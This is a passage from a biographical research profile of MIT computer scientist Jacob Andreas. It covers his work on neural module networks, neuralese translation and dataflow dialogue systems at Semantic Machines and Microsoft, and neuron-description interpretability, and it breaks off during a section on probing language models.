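# Jacob Andreas: from a Berkeley PhD in natural language processing to a tenured professorship at MIT

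## Education and doctoral research, 2008 to 2018

Jacob Andreas is a computer scientist at MIT who studies how machines learn language and how people can use language to teach and understand machines. He has been an associate professor with tenure since July 1, 2026, according to *Department of EECS Announces 2026 Promotions*, a notice from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science (EECS). The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Jacob Andreas* page also lists him as the lab's MIT lead for AI.

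Andreas works in natural language processing (NLP), the study and building of computer systems that handle human language. Most of his work uses neural networks, programs made of many simple numerical units whose connection strengths come from training on data. His doctoral research connected these networks to compositionality, an older idea from linguistics that the meaning of an expression comes from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Someone who understands "red", "shape", "above" and "circle" will understand "the red shape above the circle" on first hearing it, but a neural network that has learned from examples of each word may fail on the new combination.

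### Columbia and Cambridge

Andreas earned a BS at Columbia University (2008–2012, summa cum laude), with Michael Collins as thesis adviser. Andreas's curriculum vitae lists five papers from those years with the Columbia researchers Kathleen McKeown, Owen Rambow and Nizar Habash. The earliest two, from 2010, are about cheaper ways to collect the many human judgments a program needs to learn an old parsing problem, which part of a sentence a phrase modifies. In "she ate the pizza with a fork", the last three words describe the eating, while in "she ate the pizza with anchovies", the last two describe the pizza. A 2011 paper with Habash and Rambow was about word order in machine translation, and two from 2012 analyzed who agrees with whom and who has influence in online discussions. In 2012, Columbia gave Andreas its Theodore R. Bashkow Prize for computer science research and its Russell C.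 Mills Prize for coursework.

He spent the next year at Cambridge as a Winston Churchill Scholar, where he earned an MPhil with distinction under Stephen Clark and won the Computer Laboratory's prize for the best MPhil dissertation. He published "Semantic parsing as machine translation" with Clark and Andreas Vlachos in 2013. Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a formal representation, such as a program, that a computer can execute. For example, "What cities are in Georgia?" becomes a database query that returns the answer. The paper treated the formal representation as another foreign language and applied standard machine translation tools to it. Training a parser this way requires someone who knows the formalism to write the correct representation for every training sentence, and at Berkeley Andreas looked for ways to avoid this requirement.

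### Neural module networks

Andreas began a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013 under Dan Klein and finished in 2018. A National Science Foundation Graduate Fellowship supported him until 2016 and a Facebook Graduate Fellowship after that. He also held a Huawei–Berkeley AI fellowship, according to a notice for a talk he gave at Princeton (Princeton Computer Science, 2018). From 2014 he also worked as a research scientist at the startup Semantic Machines.

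Andreas's early Berkeley papers cover a wide range of topics, including the transcription of piano music. By 2016 his aim was more definite. According to the research summary on Facebook Research's *Jacob Andreas* page, he was looking for systems that capture the meaning of language as well as its structure, which requires relating words to things that can appear in a photograph or a database, or that a robot arm can move. NLP researchers call this grounding. The summary also mentions his interest in combining neural networks with formal linguistic structure.

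Questions about pictures suited such a hybrid because they have parts in common. "Where is the dog?" shares one step with "What color is the dog?" and another with "Where is the cat?". The usual neural approach at the time compressed the whole question into one list of numbers and the image into another, then fed both to a single fixed network that picked an answer. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (2015), Andreas, Marcus Rohrbach, Trevor Darrell and Klein instead built a separate network for each question from small reusable networks that they called modules. Rohrbach and Darrell were also at Berkeley. The paper appeared the next year at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as *Neural Module Networks* (2016).

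Most of the modules pass each other heatmaps, which are grids of numbers laid over the image, high where something relevant is and low elsewhere. There are five types of module. An `attend` module makes a heatmap from the image, `re-attend` turns one heatmap into another, and `combine` merges two. The other two types produce answers. A `classify` module takes the image and a heatmap and returns a label such as "brown", while `measure` takes only a heatmap and returns a yes, a no or a count.

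For example, one of the paper's questions is "Is there a red shape above a circle?" The picture might be a three-by-three grid with a red triangle in the top middle cell, a green circle in the center and a red square at the bottom left.

1. An off-the-shelf parser works out the grammatical relations between the words. A filter keeps the ones close to the question word and throws away articles and similar small words, which leaves something like `is(red, above(circle))`.
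2. Fixed rules turn this expression into a layout, the plan of the network. The innermost words become `attend` modules. Words in between become `re-attend` modules if they have one input and `combine` modules if they have two. The outermost becomes `measure`, because this is a yes-or-no question. The layout is `measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))`.
3. The program wires up those modules and runs them on the picture. `attend[red]` lights up the top middle and bottom left cells, and `attend[circle]` lights up the center. `re-attend[above]` shifts that second heatmap up by a cell, to the top middle.
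4. `combine[and]` keeps only what is bright in both heatmaps, which is the top middle cell. `measure[is]` receives a heatmap with something in it and returns "yes".

If the triangle moves to the bottom row, the two heatmaps stop overlapping and the answer becomes "no".

The `attend[red]` module learns to find red things rather than being programmed to. The training data contain only images, questions and answers, and the name in the brackets is a label for the researchers' convenience. Every network whose question mentions "red" uses the same module weights, which pushes the module toward responding to red regions because doing so is useful in all of those networks.

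To test the idea on questions that need several steps, Andreas and colleagues made SHAPES, a dataset with 15,616 images and 244 yes-or-no questions about simple arrangements of colored shapes. Module networks answered 90.6% correctly. A conventional network scored 65.3%, barely above the 63.0% from always giving the more common answer, and on the longer questions it did no better than that strategy. In the most informative test, the researchers left the longest questions, which needed six modules, out of training. Accuracy on those questions was then 89.7%, slightly higher than when they were included. This is the compositional generalization the design was meant to produce, though the dataset needed only eight different modules.

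The module network was less successful on photographs than on shapes. The VQA dataset pairs more than 200,000 images with questions that people wrote. On its development test, the module network alone scored 42.7%, while a baseline that received only the question scored 48.8%. People's questions have predictable answers (bears tend to be brown), and the parser's filter discards many of the clues in the question. The full system therefore averaged the module network's answer with that of a conventional network that processed the question. It scored 55.1% on the final test, against 54.1% for the best earlier result in the comparison. This one-point lead was much smaller than the 25-point lead on shapes, partly because most VQA questions ask for only one or two pieces of information, so there is little to gain from combining modules.

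The parser was another weak point. Andreas and colleagues checked 50 parses by hand and found that the parser got 80–90% of simple questions about an object's properties right but often got harder ones wrong. For example, it turned "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" into `be(people, likely)`. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the field, credited module networks with an advantage on compositional questions but also identified parsing as the bottleneck that limited them.

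### Learning the layout as well

The second paper, *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016), relied less on fixed rules. The system still started from a grammatical parse, but used it only to propose a handful of candidate layouts. A small network scored the candidates, and the system picked one at random in proportion to the scores. For "What cities are in Georgia?" the desired layout is `(and find[city] (relate[in] lookup[Georgia]))`, which finds the cities, finds everything in Georgia, and keeps the overlap. The modules no longer depended on a two-dimensional picture, so the same system could answer questions from a database.

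Choosing a layout is an all-or-nothing step, and ordinary neural network training, which works by nudging numbers smoothly, can't pass through it. The paper borrowed a method from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and reward. Write x for the question, w for the image or database, z for the layout and y for the correct answer. The layout scorer then follows the average of

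∇ log p(z | x) · log p(y | z, w)

over the layouts it samples. The first factor is the direction that makes the sampled layout more likely, and the second grades how well the resulting network answered. Layouts that lead to correct answers gain ground on those that don't. Nobody has to supply a correct layout, which was precisely the expense of the 2013 approach.

| Test (accuracy, %) | Best earlier system compared | Module network, fixed layouts | Module network, learned layouts |
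|---|---|---|---|
| VQA, photographs | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| GeoQA, US geography | 51 | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| GeoQA with yes-or-no questions kept distinct | none | 35.7 | 42.9 |

These were the best published results on both tasks, and the paper won a best paper award at the NAACL conference in 2016. By then the fixed-layout system had improved from 55.1% to 58.7% on VQA. The margins warrant some caution. GeoQA has only 263 questions, so a lead of 2.6 points amounts to about seven of them. On VQA the system did best with very simple layouts, at most two conditions joined by "and", and it still needed a direct route from question to answer to pick up common-sense regularities. The clearest gain is in the last row, where the system had to distinguish "What cities are in Texas?" from "Are there any cities in Texas?", so choosing the right structure mattered.

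Andreas also worked on two sequels whose first author was Ronghang Hu. In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) removed the parser, which they called brittle, and trained a network to write the layout directly, at first by imitating expert layouts. On CLEVR, a larger dataset of compositional questions about rendered objects, this cut error by nearly half relative to strong competitors. In *Explainable Neural Computation*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) asked whether explicit modules make a model easier for people to interpret.

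Part of the appeal of module networks was that a person could follow the reasoning. In SHAPES, the heatmaps looked right in the examples that Andreas and colleagues inspected. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) systematically checked the modules' intermediate outputs on harder, natural data from NLVR2, which has sentences about pairs of photographs, and DROP, which has questions about paragraphs of text. The outputs did not match the modules' names. Because training rewards only the final answer, a module labeled "find the dogs" can highlight something else, and the network can still answer correctly if a later module compensates.

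Subramanian and colleagues collected human-annotated intermediate outputs for 536 NLVR2 examples and 215 DROP examples, then tested ways to make the modules perform their intended functions. The modules did so more reliably when the researchers changed their designs, trained them directly on approximate versions of their intended outputs, or gave each module its own words without information from the rest of the sentence, which makes it harder for one module to do another's job. Accuracy fell only slightly. The objection therefore doesn't rule out the architecture, but it does show that a readable layout doesn't by itself explain what the network computes.

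### Sketches for agents

With Klein and the Berkeley roboticist Sergey Levine, Andreas applied the modular idea to agents that act. Their 2016 paper, *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, addressed tasks that give a reward only at the end. In a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft, an agent that moves at random will almost never gather wood, carry it to the right workbench and earn the reward for making planks. Other researchers had programmed rewards for the intermediate steps. Andreas and colleagues supplied only a sketch, a short list of named steps. The sketches for "make planks" and "make sticks" both begin with "get wood", and the agent receives no definition of that step.

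Each name gets its own small network, a subpolicy, which chooses actions until it issues a stop signal and hands control to the next one in the sketch. Because "get wood" occurs in several tasks, its subpolicy has to work in all of them, the same requirement that shapes `attend[red]`. Training starts with short sketches and moves to longer ones as the agent improves. In the crafting game, the modular agent completed 89% of tasks, against 44–49% for three alternatives. Given sketches for two tasks it had never practiced, it succeeded 77% of the time from the start, against 1% for a single large network that took the whole sketch as input, though two tasks are a small sample. The paper received an honorable mention for best paper at the ICML conference in 2017.

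### Translating neuralese

In 2016, researchers had begun training pairs of neural networks to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. The networks invented their own language, which worked well but which no one could read. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) tried to translate it into English in *Translating Neuralese*. Anca Dragan studies how people and robots interact at Berkeley. In their main example, two cars that cannot see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. The messages might give the cars' coordinates or only signal when they enter and leave, and it is hard for an observer to tell which.

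Ordinary machine translation learns from texts that exist in both languages, and no such texts exist for neuralese. The paper matches messages by the beliefs they ought to produce. If a listener in situation x_b receives the message z, Bayes' rule gives a probability for each situation x_a the speaker might be in:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

Two messages are good translations of each other when these distributions are close on average across the contexts where the first message occurs. The paper measures closeness by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different.

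Andreas and colleagues chose translations that preserve meaning over those that merely make the listener act correctly, because they wanted people to come away with true beliefs about the system. Suppose one language has a word for "hexagon", the other has only "few sides" and "many sides", and the listener must pull a lever according to the shape's size. "Few sides" may be the only message sure to make the listener pull the correct lever, so a translator designed only for success would call the hexagon few-sided. They also proved a limit on how much reward is lost by preserving meaning. In an idealized one-message game with rewards from 0 to 1, a rational listener loses at most √(2D) in expected reward if the average divergence is at most D.

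They recorded nearly 400 driving games between paid online players, with more than 2,000 messages. A simulated human listener then received translated neuralese and guessed which of two situations the car was in. It was right 57% of the time with belief matching, 50% with random translations and 45% with a method modeled on conventional machine translation, compared with 77% when it received real human messages. Belief matching therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between chance and human messages. Results were better in simpler games about naming colors and birds, and on colors the listener did slightly better with translated neuralese than with human descriptions.

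### Learning with latent language

In the last of these projects, *Learning with Latent Language* (2017), which appeared at NAACL in 2018, Andreas, Klein and Levine considered how a system could learn a new concept from about five examples. A flexible neural network trained on so little data will usually fit accidental features of the examples, so they had the system state its hypothesis in English.

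It first trains an interpreter f on other tasks that come with human descriptions. Given a description w, the interpreter turns an input x into an output. To learn a new task, the system leaves the interpreter's weights η alone and searches for the sentence that best accounts for the examples:

minimize over w: Σ L(f(x; η, w), y)

where L is the size of the error. There are far too many sentences to try, so a second network, trained to guess descriptions from examples, proposes up to a hundred and the interpreter keeps the best. The new task itself comes with no language at all.

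On a string-editing test, the system was given five words transformed by a hidden rule and had to transform a sixth. It got 76% exactly right, against 62% for the best method without descriptions. On a test of visual concepts, it scored 70% against 64%. Much of the gain seems to come from searching over many descriptions. On the string-editing validation set, the system scored 66% with a single proposed description, the same as the best baseline, and 80% with a hundred. When it had to learn to interpret the descriptions itself, it did better with sentences (80%) than with regular expressions, a formal notation for text patterns (76%), even though some of the human annotators had written "I have no idea" as their description. Accuracy rose to 90% when a ready-made program executed the regular expressions, so a formal language remains the better choice where such a program exists.

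Andreas and colleagues say the descriptions also help people, because they show what rule the system has inferred. Their image experiments support this claim less well than their string-editing experiments do. As with the modules, the descriptions could be useful without being accurate. The system often classified images correctly using descriptions that rarely matched the true concept, sometimes because several descriptions fit the examples and sometimes because part of a description was enough to classify the image.

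### The thesis

Andreas gathered this research into his dissertation, *Learning from Language* (2018). Klein chaired the committee, which also included Darrell, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Jordan. Andreas gave a talk with the same title at MIT that year. According to MIT CSAIL's *EECS Special Seminar* notice, he described natural language as a library of concepts and ways of combining them, which holds a great deal of information about how people understand the world. He argued that machine learning could use this library as a source of reusable reasoning steps for answering questions, as a scaffold for agents that learn by reinforcement, and as a tool for understanding what neural networks represent.

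The evidence is strongest for the first two uses, especially where a test required new combinations of familiar parts, as with the six-module questions and the unpracticed crafting tasks. Evidence for the third use was weakest as of 2018. Calling everything in this work "language" is a slight stretch, since a policy sketch is a list of symbols, not a sentence. The Thesis Review, a podcast about dissertations, interviewed Andreas about the work in 2020, when he had been on the MIT faculty for a year. The topics included neuralese and the prospect of more interpretable models.

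## Work at Semantic Machines and Microsoft, 2014 to 2024

During most of his doctorate and his first years at MIT, Andreas had a second job building conversational assistants. His curriculum vitae lists him as a research scientist at the startup Semantic Machines from 2014 to 2018. Microsoft bought the company in 2018, and he stayed on as a senior researcher until 2021 and then as a principal researcher until 2024. His Microsoft staff profile listed him on the Semantic Machines team.

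### The company

Speech technology specialists who had worked at Apple and Nuance founded Semantic Machines in 2014, according to Xconomy's *Microsoft Snaps Up Semantic Machines to Push Conversational A.I* (2018). Dan Roth was chief executive. *Welcoming Joe DiMento to BCV*, a page by the investor Bain Capital Ventures, lists four co-founders: Klein, Larry Gillick, Jordan Cohen and Damon Pender. Klein, who was Andreas's adviser, was chief scientist, and Gillick had been chief speech scientist for Apple's Siri. Percy Liang, a Stanford professor, was lead scientist.

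Microsoft (2018) announced its purchase of Semantic Machines on May 20, 2018, and said it would set up a center for conversational AI in Berkeley. It did not disclose the price. Xconomy reported that Semantic Machines had more than 30 employees and had raised at least $12.4 million from investors.

Assistants of the time, such as Siri and Microsoft's Cortana, used machine learning mainly to guess what kind of request a user was making. A handwritten program, called a skill, then filled in a fixed set of slots, such as the place and date for a weather forecast. Each skill worked alone, but some tasks needed several to share information. In a 2019 article from Microsoft, Roth gave the example of checking the weather before scheduling a meeting on a café patio, which needs both a weather skill and a calendar skill. Semantic Machines wanted its system to learn the steps of a task from examples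 and recombine them for requests that no programmer had anticipated. Microsoft demonstrated a calendar application that year and planned to put the technology into all its conversational products.

### Conversations as programs

Bufe, Burkett and colleagues (2020) described the system in *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis*, published in the journal TACL. The paper has more than 40 authors, including Andreas, Klein, Jason Eisner, Adam Pauls and Hao Fang. According to his Microsoft profile, Andreas helped develop the way the system represents the state of a conversation and the models that word its replies.

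The system uses semantic parsing, with a neural network writing a program for each request. A blog post by the team at Microsoft gives the example "What's the temperature going to be like when I get coffee with Megan?" The program has to work out who Megan is, find the coffee date in the calendar, get its start time and send that time to a weather service. The network only has to combine four steps that other requests also use, whereas a slot-filling system would need a special skill for weather during events with people. Module networks similarly reused their parts across questions about pictures.

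Unlike a single question, a request in a conversation can depend on what came before. "How about three?" could propose a new time for a meeting, ask about the weather at three o'clock or change the size of a dinner reservation. The system therefore keeps every program it has run in a dataflow graph. Each node is a value or a function call, and the links show which results feed into which calls. New requests extend the graph and can use what is already there through two operations. The `refer` operation finds an earlier item, and `revise` repeats an earlier computation with something changed.

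Suppose a user asks what time on Tuesday the planning meeting is, hears the answer, and then says, "Sorry, I meant all-hands."

1. The network translates the question into `start(findEvent(EventSpec(name='planning', start=DateTimeSpec(weekday=tuesday))))`. Read from the inside out, this describes an event called "planning" on a Tuesday, looks it up, and returns its start time.
2. The system adds these steps to the graph and runs them. The answer is noon.
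3. The network translates the correction into `revise(rootLoc=RoleConstraint(output), oldLoc=Constraint[String](), new='all-hands')`. The first argument identifies the computation to repeat, which is the one that produced the last answer. The second identifies the part to replace, which is a piece of text, and the third supplies the replacement.
4. The system finds the parts of the graph that fit. The matching piece of text is the name "planning", so it copies the earlier computation with "all-hands" in that position and runs the copy. The answer is 2:30 pm.

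The correction doesn't include Tuesday or a time, but the network doesn't have to supply them because the copied steps already contain them. The original computation also stays in the graph, so the user can still ask about the planning meeting later.

`refer` works in a similar way. If the user asks "What day of the week is that?", the program is `dayOfWeek(refer())`. A more specific phrase such as "the Thursday meeting" adds a constraint, so only events on a Thursday qualify. When several items qualify, the system uses a handwritten rule to choose the one the fewest links away from the user's last request. If nothing recent fits, the system searches the calendar or contact list instead.

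The same mechanism handles errors. A request about February 30 produces an error at the node for the date, and the steps that depend on it don't run. The assistant explains the problem, and a reply such as "I meant March" becomes a `revise` that changes the month. Missing information is also treated as an error. If someone says only "Create a meeting", the system reports that the name is missing, asks for it and patches in the answer. In slot-filling systems, by contrast, designers usually had to script which questions to ask and in what order.

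### The dataset and the accuracy figures

Bufe and colleagues released SMCalFlow, a dataset of 41,517 English conversations with 155,923 user turns about calendars, weather, places and people. Paid online workers played the user without a script. Annotators played the assistant, writing the correct program for each message and choosing a reply from a list that the system generated. The programs have a median of 40 function calls and draw on 338 function and argument names. The corresponding figures are 29 and 35 for MultiWOZ, a widely used dataset of booking conversations that the team converted to the same format.

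To measure what `refer` and `revise` contributed, the team trained the same type of neural network on a second version of the data in which the programs spelled out the earlier steps in full, though the network could still copy from previous programs. A prediction counted as correct only if the whole program matched.

| SMCalFlow test turns | Number of turns | Programs with `refer` and `revise` | Programs spelled out in full |
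|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21,224 | 66.5% | 60.6% |
| With a reference to an earlier turn | 8,965 | 57.4% | 46.5% |
| With a revision of an earlier turn | 3,315 | 56.5% | 47.4% |

The advantage is largest where the design should help most. The 66.5% accuracy is better than it looks, because people disagree about the right program too. When two more annotators reviewed each test conversation, they left only 75% of turns unchanged. Of 100 mistakes the team examined by hand, 15 were acceptable alternative readings. But in 21 the program left out something the user had asked for, and in seven it contained a name or other detail the user had never mentioned.

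Besides comparing two versions of its own system, the team tested the dataflow system on MultiWOZ against TRADE, the best existing system there. The dataflow system tracked the user's request correctly on 46.7% of turns, against 45.4% for TRADE, and got 22.0% of conversations right from beginning to end, against 16.8%. The special operations mattered much less here, since the version without them also scored 46.7% on single turns. Bufe and colleagues attribute this to the simpler references in MultiWOZ. The evidence for `refer` and `revise` therefore comes mostly from SMCalFlow, which the team designed and annotated with those operations in mind.

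### Replies that match what the assistant did

In its September 2020 blog post, the team gave another reason for representing a user's intent as an explicit program. An assistant that people use has to be truthful, and its engineers have to be able to control it. Both are hard to achieve with a network that goes directly from the conversation to a reply. For example, a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next word or word fragment, can write a fluent sentence that is false.

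Fang, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) developed this argument in *The Whole Truth and Nothing But the Truth*, published in the Findings volume of the 2023 ACL conference. Andreas, Klein, Eisner and Pauls were again coauthors. Users often can't check what an assistant tells them, so even occasional false reports could do serious damage and make them lose trust in it. The paper's example is an assistant that mishears a name and schedules a meeting with Tara Smith instead of Sarah Smith. If it only confirms that the meeting is booked, the user will assume all is well, whereas repeating the name lets the user correct it. The assistant therefore needs to describe its action as well as the result, and the dataflow graph records both.

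The system generates a reply in two stages. In the first, called dataflow transduction, it applies handwritten rules to the graph to produce a small grammar that defines the permitted replies. For any search for events on a given date, one rule counts the events, selects the first and supplies a template like "I found [number] event [date]. It's [event]." Other rules supply ways to describe the date or the event. Each blank is tied to a particular node in the graph, so it can't be filled with a different number from elsewhere in the conversation.

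Rules like this one are accurate but clumsy, and can produce "I found 2 event on Monday." The second stage, constrained decoding, lets a language model choose the wording. The model builds the reply piece by piece and keeps the five most probable partial replies at each step. The system rejects any partial reply that cannot be completed in a way the grammar permits.

Fang and colleagues tested this on calendar questions from SMCalFlow, for which they wrote 187 rules in a matter of hours. Paid online workers judged 297 replies from each system.

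| Source of the reply | Grammatical | Relevant | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the grammar | 62.3% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| Language model alone | 98.7% | 93.3% | 82.2% |
| Language model constrained by the grammar | 99.0% | 96.6% | 91.6% |
| Reference replies from the dataset | 99.0% | 98.0% | 92.3% |

The language model alone made false statements in nearly a fifth of its replies, such as changing an event's time from 4:00 to 5:00, even though its input included the correct result. The constrained version did almost as well as the reference replies. When the researchers checked the reference replies marked untruthful, they found tied votes, judges' mistakes and questionable data, so 92.3% was close to the highest score possible. Two of the researchers also rated 100 MultiWOZ replies themselves, and judged the constrained system truthful in all 100 and an existing neural system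 truthful in 89.

The guarantee covers only the match between the reply and the program, so a reply can accurately describe an action that the user didn't want. It also holds only if the rules are correct. The system can be truthful but unhelpful. When asked to find any events from the previous March, it once answered "Looks like it" and left out the event. Someone also has to write new rules for each new domain.

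Andreas's curriculum vitae also lists six US patents from his work on these assistants, dated 2019 to 2022, on subjects including error recovery and generating replies.

### After general-purpose language models

Both systems depended on labeled conversations. Without training on SMCalFlow, the language model that Fang and colleagues used produced almost no correct replies, even with the grammar to guide it. Larger models trained on text and code need much less labeled data. Andreas helped demonstrate this in *Language-to-Code Translation with a Single Labeled Example* (2024), written with Kaj Bostrom, Fang, Eisner, Benjamin Van Durme and other Microsoft colleagues. Their method gives a language model a collection of programs and has it guess, then refine, a plain-English description of each one. With one labeled program and 100 unlabeled ones, it reached up to 85% of the performance of a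 system trained on a full set of labels.

Developers now commonly give a general-purpose model access to outside software, or tools, and the model selects which to call. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) groups the methods into instructions in the prompt, training on examples of tool use, and reinforcement learning. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in research from getting a single call right to coordinating many over a long task while keeping track of intermediate results. The question about coffee with Megan required the same kind of coordination on a small scale.

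Some newer assistants still keep an executable record of the conversation, though the network that writes it has changed since 2020. In *PyTOD*, Coca, Tseng and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apple, had a language model write a few lines of Python for each request. If a user searching for flights adds a destination, the model writes `x1.destination_city = "San Diego"`, which updates the earlier search without restating it. The system runs the code and uses any errors to correct it. PyTOD achieved the best published results on a large test of tracking users' requests, in which 77% of the conversations involved a service absent from the training data.

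Klein thinks reliability is still a problem. In his five years at Microsoft after the sale, he regularly saw impressive prototypes that turned out to be impossible to ship, according to the notes to *Why LLMs Are Plausibility Engines, Not Truth Engines*, an interview on the podcast Chain of Thought. He and Roth have since founded Scaled Cognition, which builds models for customer service and raised $100 million in 2026. The company says its model does not make things up, but it has yet to prove this with real customers, according to The Next Web's *Scaled Cognition raises $100M to build AI that won’t hallucinate*.

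## Founding a research group at MIT, 2019 to 2022

Andreas became an assistant professor of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT in July 2019 and joined its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), while keeping his post at Microsoft. When MIT's School of Engineering announced the appointment, it highlighted two aims from his dissertation: using language to help machines learn and using it to understand how models behave.

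The Language and Intelligence group he founded, also called Lingo, pursued both. According to MIT CSAIL's *Language & Intelligence at MIT*, a profile from about 2022, the group wanted to build systems that learn from instructions, explain their decisions and generalize as people do. People get much of their abstract knowledge from descriptions, whereas most machine learning research relied on demonstrations or interaction. The group also wanted to know whether the features that neural networks discover match ideas people already have names for. Andreas said in the profile that he wanted people to be able to use ordinary language for every problem they now solve with programming languages.

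### Students and collaborators

Andreas's curriculum vitae lists five doctoral students who started with him in 2019 and four more who started by 2022. The table pairs each student with an early research topic from the group's publication list, MIT CSAIL's *Papers*.

| Student | Started | Co-adviser | Early subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekin Akyürek | 2019 | none | Compositional generalization from few examples |
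| Evan Hernandez | 2019 | none | Describing parts of networks in words |
| Athul Paul Jacob | 2019 | none | Communication and game playing |
| Alana Marzoev | 2019 | Mike Cafarella | Bridging artificial and natural sentences as training data |
| Lio Wong | 2019 | Joshua Tenenbaum | Language as a guide for learning programs |
| Belinda Li | 2020 | none | What language models represent about the world |
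| Pratyusha Sharma | 2021 | Antonio Torralba | Language for robots, and sperm whale communication |
| Gabriel Grand | 2021 | Joshua Tenenbaum | The concepts people use to describe objects |
| Alexis Ross | 2022 | none | Teaching that adapts to a student's misconceptions |

Cafarella is a database researcher, and Tenenbaum is a cognitive scientist. Torralba, who studies computer vision, also worked on the group's descriptions of image networks. From 2022, Andreas shared two postdoctoral researchers, Anna Ivanova and Chengxu Zhuang, with Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist who studies language in the brain. Fedorenko's work with Andreas included comparing neural networks with brain activity and, with Zhuang, testing whether images help a model learn word meanings from limited data.

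### Describing neurons in words

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network computes and why it behaves as it does. One approach is to find out which inputs activate each of the network's units, or neurons. An earlier method, NetDissect, gave each neuron in an image network the best-fitting label, such as "water", from a fixed list. But a neuron may respond to something no single label covers, or to several unrelated things.

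In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Jesse Mu, then at Stanford, and Andreas described neurons with logical formulas instead of single labels. They studied 512 neurons in a network that recognizes scenes, using photographs in which people had already marked the locations of 1,105 concepts.

1. For each neuron, the method marks the parts of the photographs where its activity is in the top 0.5%.
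2. It compares this region with the region for each concept. The score is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either, so a perfect match scores 1.
3. It keeps the ten best concepts, extends each with another concept using AND, OR or NOT, and keeps the ten best formulas. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

The method described one neuron as `(water OR river) AND NOT blue`. It found that another, which NetDissect had labeled "bullring", responded to sports fields in general, though not football fields. Using formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, an increase of 68%. That is still a loose fit, and the method can't identify anything missing from the concept list. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 31% responded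 to at least some unrelated things.

Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to predict mistakes. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the answer "swimming hole", and when they colored the water blue in a photograph, the network's answer changed to "grotto". In a second network, which classifies whether one sentence follows from another, they found a neuron that links "nobody" to contradiction. Changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" produced a wrong answer. In this network, neurons that were easier to explain were associated with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.60), because a rule simple enough to fit a short formula is usually too simple for the task. In the scene network, the correlation was positive (0.31).

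Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, did away with the fixed list. Their method, MILAN, writes a phrase for each neuron. It first collects the 15 images that activate the neuron most and masks everything except the regions where it responds. To teach the system what such regions have in common, the researchers paid people to describe 20,000 neurons from seven networks, with three descriptions for each. MILAN then generates up to 50 candidate descriptions and chooses the one with the highest value of

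log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe the image regions E with the phrase d, and p(d) is the probability of that phrase regardless of the neuron. Subtracting the second term favors specific descriptions over ones that would fit almost anything. At full weight, the term would also penalize common words such as "the" and produce clumsy phrases, so the researchers reduced its weight to a fifth.

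In one experiment, they used the descriptions to repair a network. They trained it on images of ten kinds of object, half of them with the correct name written in the corner. When they tested it on images with a random name in the corner, its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% without the misleading text. They used MILAN's descriptions to find 300 neurons related to text, and deleting 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 points. They had used the misleading images to decide how many neurons to delete. When they decided without those images, the gain was 3.1 points, while deleting neurons without regard to their descriptions gained less than one point.

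MILAN's descriptions matched human ones better than NetDissect's labels or Mu and Andreas's formulas did, but they could be vague or wrong. For example, MILAN described a neuron that responded to brass instruments, among other things, as "noodle dishes". MILAN also depends on its hand-labeled dataset, which limits its use on other tasks, as *CoSy* (2024) points out. A later method, *DeViL* (2023), scored only slightly higher on average when trained on the same descriptions (0.382 against 0.362 on a measure of similarity to human wording). The step-by-step search that Mu and Andreas used can miss the best logical formula, a problem that *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses.

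### What language models represent

To predict the next word, a language model first computes a pattern of numbers, called an internal representation, from the text it has read. In 2021, researchers disagreed about whether these numbers could represent the situation a text describes or only which words tend to occur together. Some argued that a model that learns from text alone can't represent meaning at all.

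Plenty of failures supported them. In a talk that June, Andreas (2021) used a story in which Janet wants to buy Jack a top and Penny objects that he already has one. OpenAI's model GPT-3 continued the story with Janet saying she would get Jack a top.

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested whether models keep track of a situation in much simpler texts. For example, if a chest contains only a key, it is empty after "You pick up the key", although this is never stated. They took two language models, BART and T5, already trained on large collections of ordinary text, and trained them further on descriptions of two small worlds.

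In Alchemy, each text begins with the contents of several beakers, such as "the first beaker has 2 green". It then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix the liquids, and the model learns to predict the next instruction. TextWorld is a text adventure game with rooms, doors, keys and containers. The model receives the player's actions and the game's replies, and some facts remain unknown because the player hasn't explored everything. Neither model received a separate record of the true situation.

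Li and colleagues then used a probe to look for that situation in the network's internal representations. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen piece of information out of those representations, such as the state of a beaker in Alchemy.

1. The language model reads the text. Its numbers for the words that introduce the beaker also depend on the later instructions, because this part of the model processes the whole text together. The probe averages these numbers into a single list, v.
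2. The same language model reads each possible statement about the beaker's final contents, such as "the first beaker has 1 red", and produces a list of numbers e for each one.
3. The probe chooses the statement with the highest value of e · Wv. W is a table of weights that the probe learns from examples with known answers, while the language model itself stays fixed.

The TextWorld probe is similar but classifies each statement as true, false or unknown. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the probe got every statement right, first for individual items and then for the whole situation.

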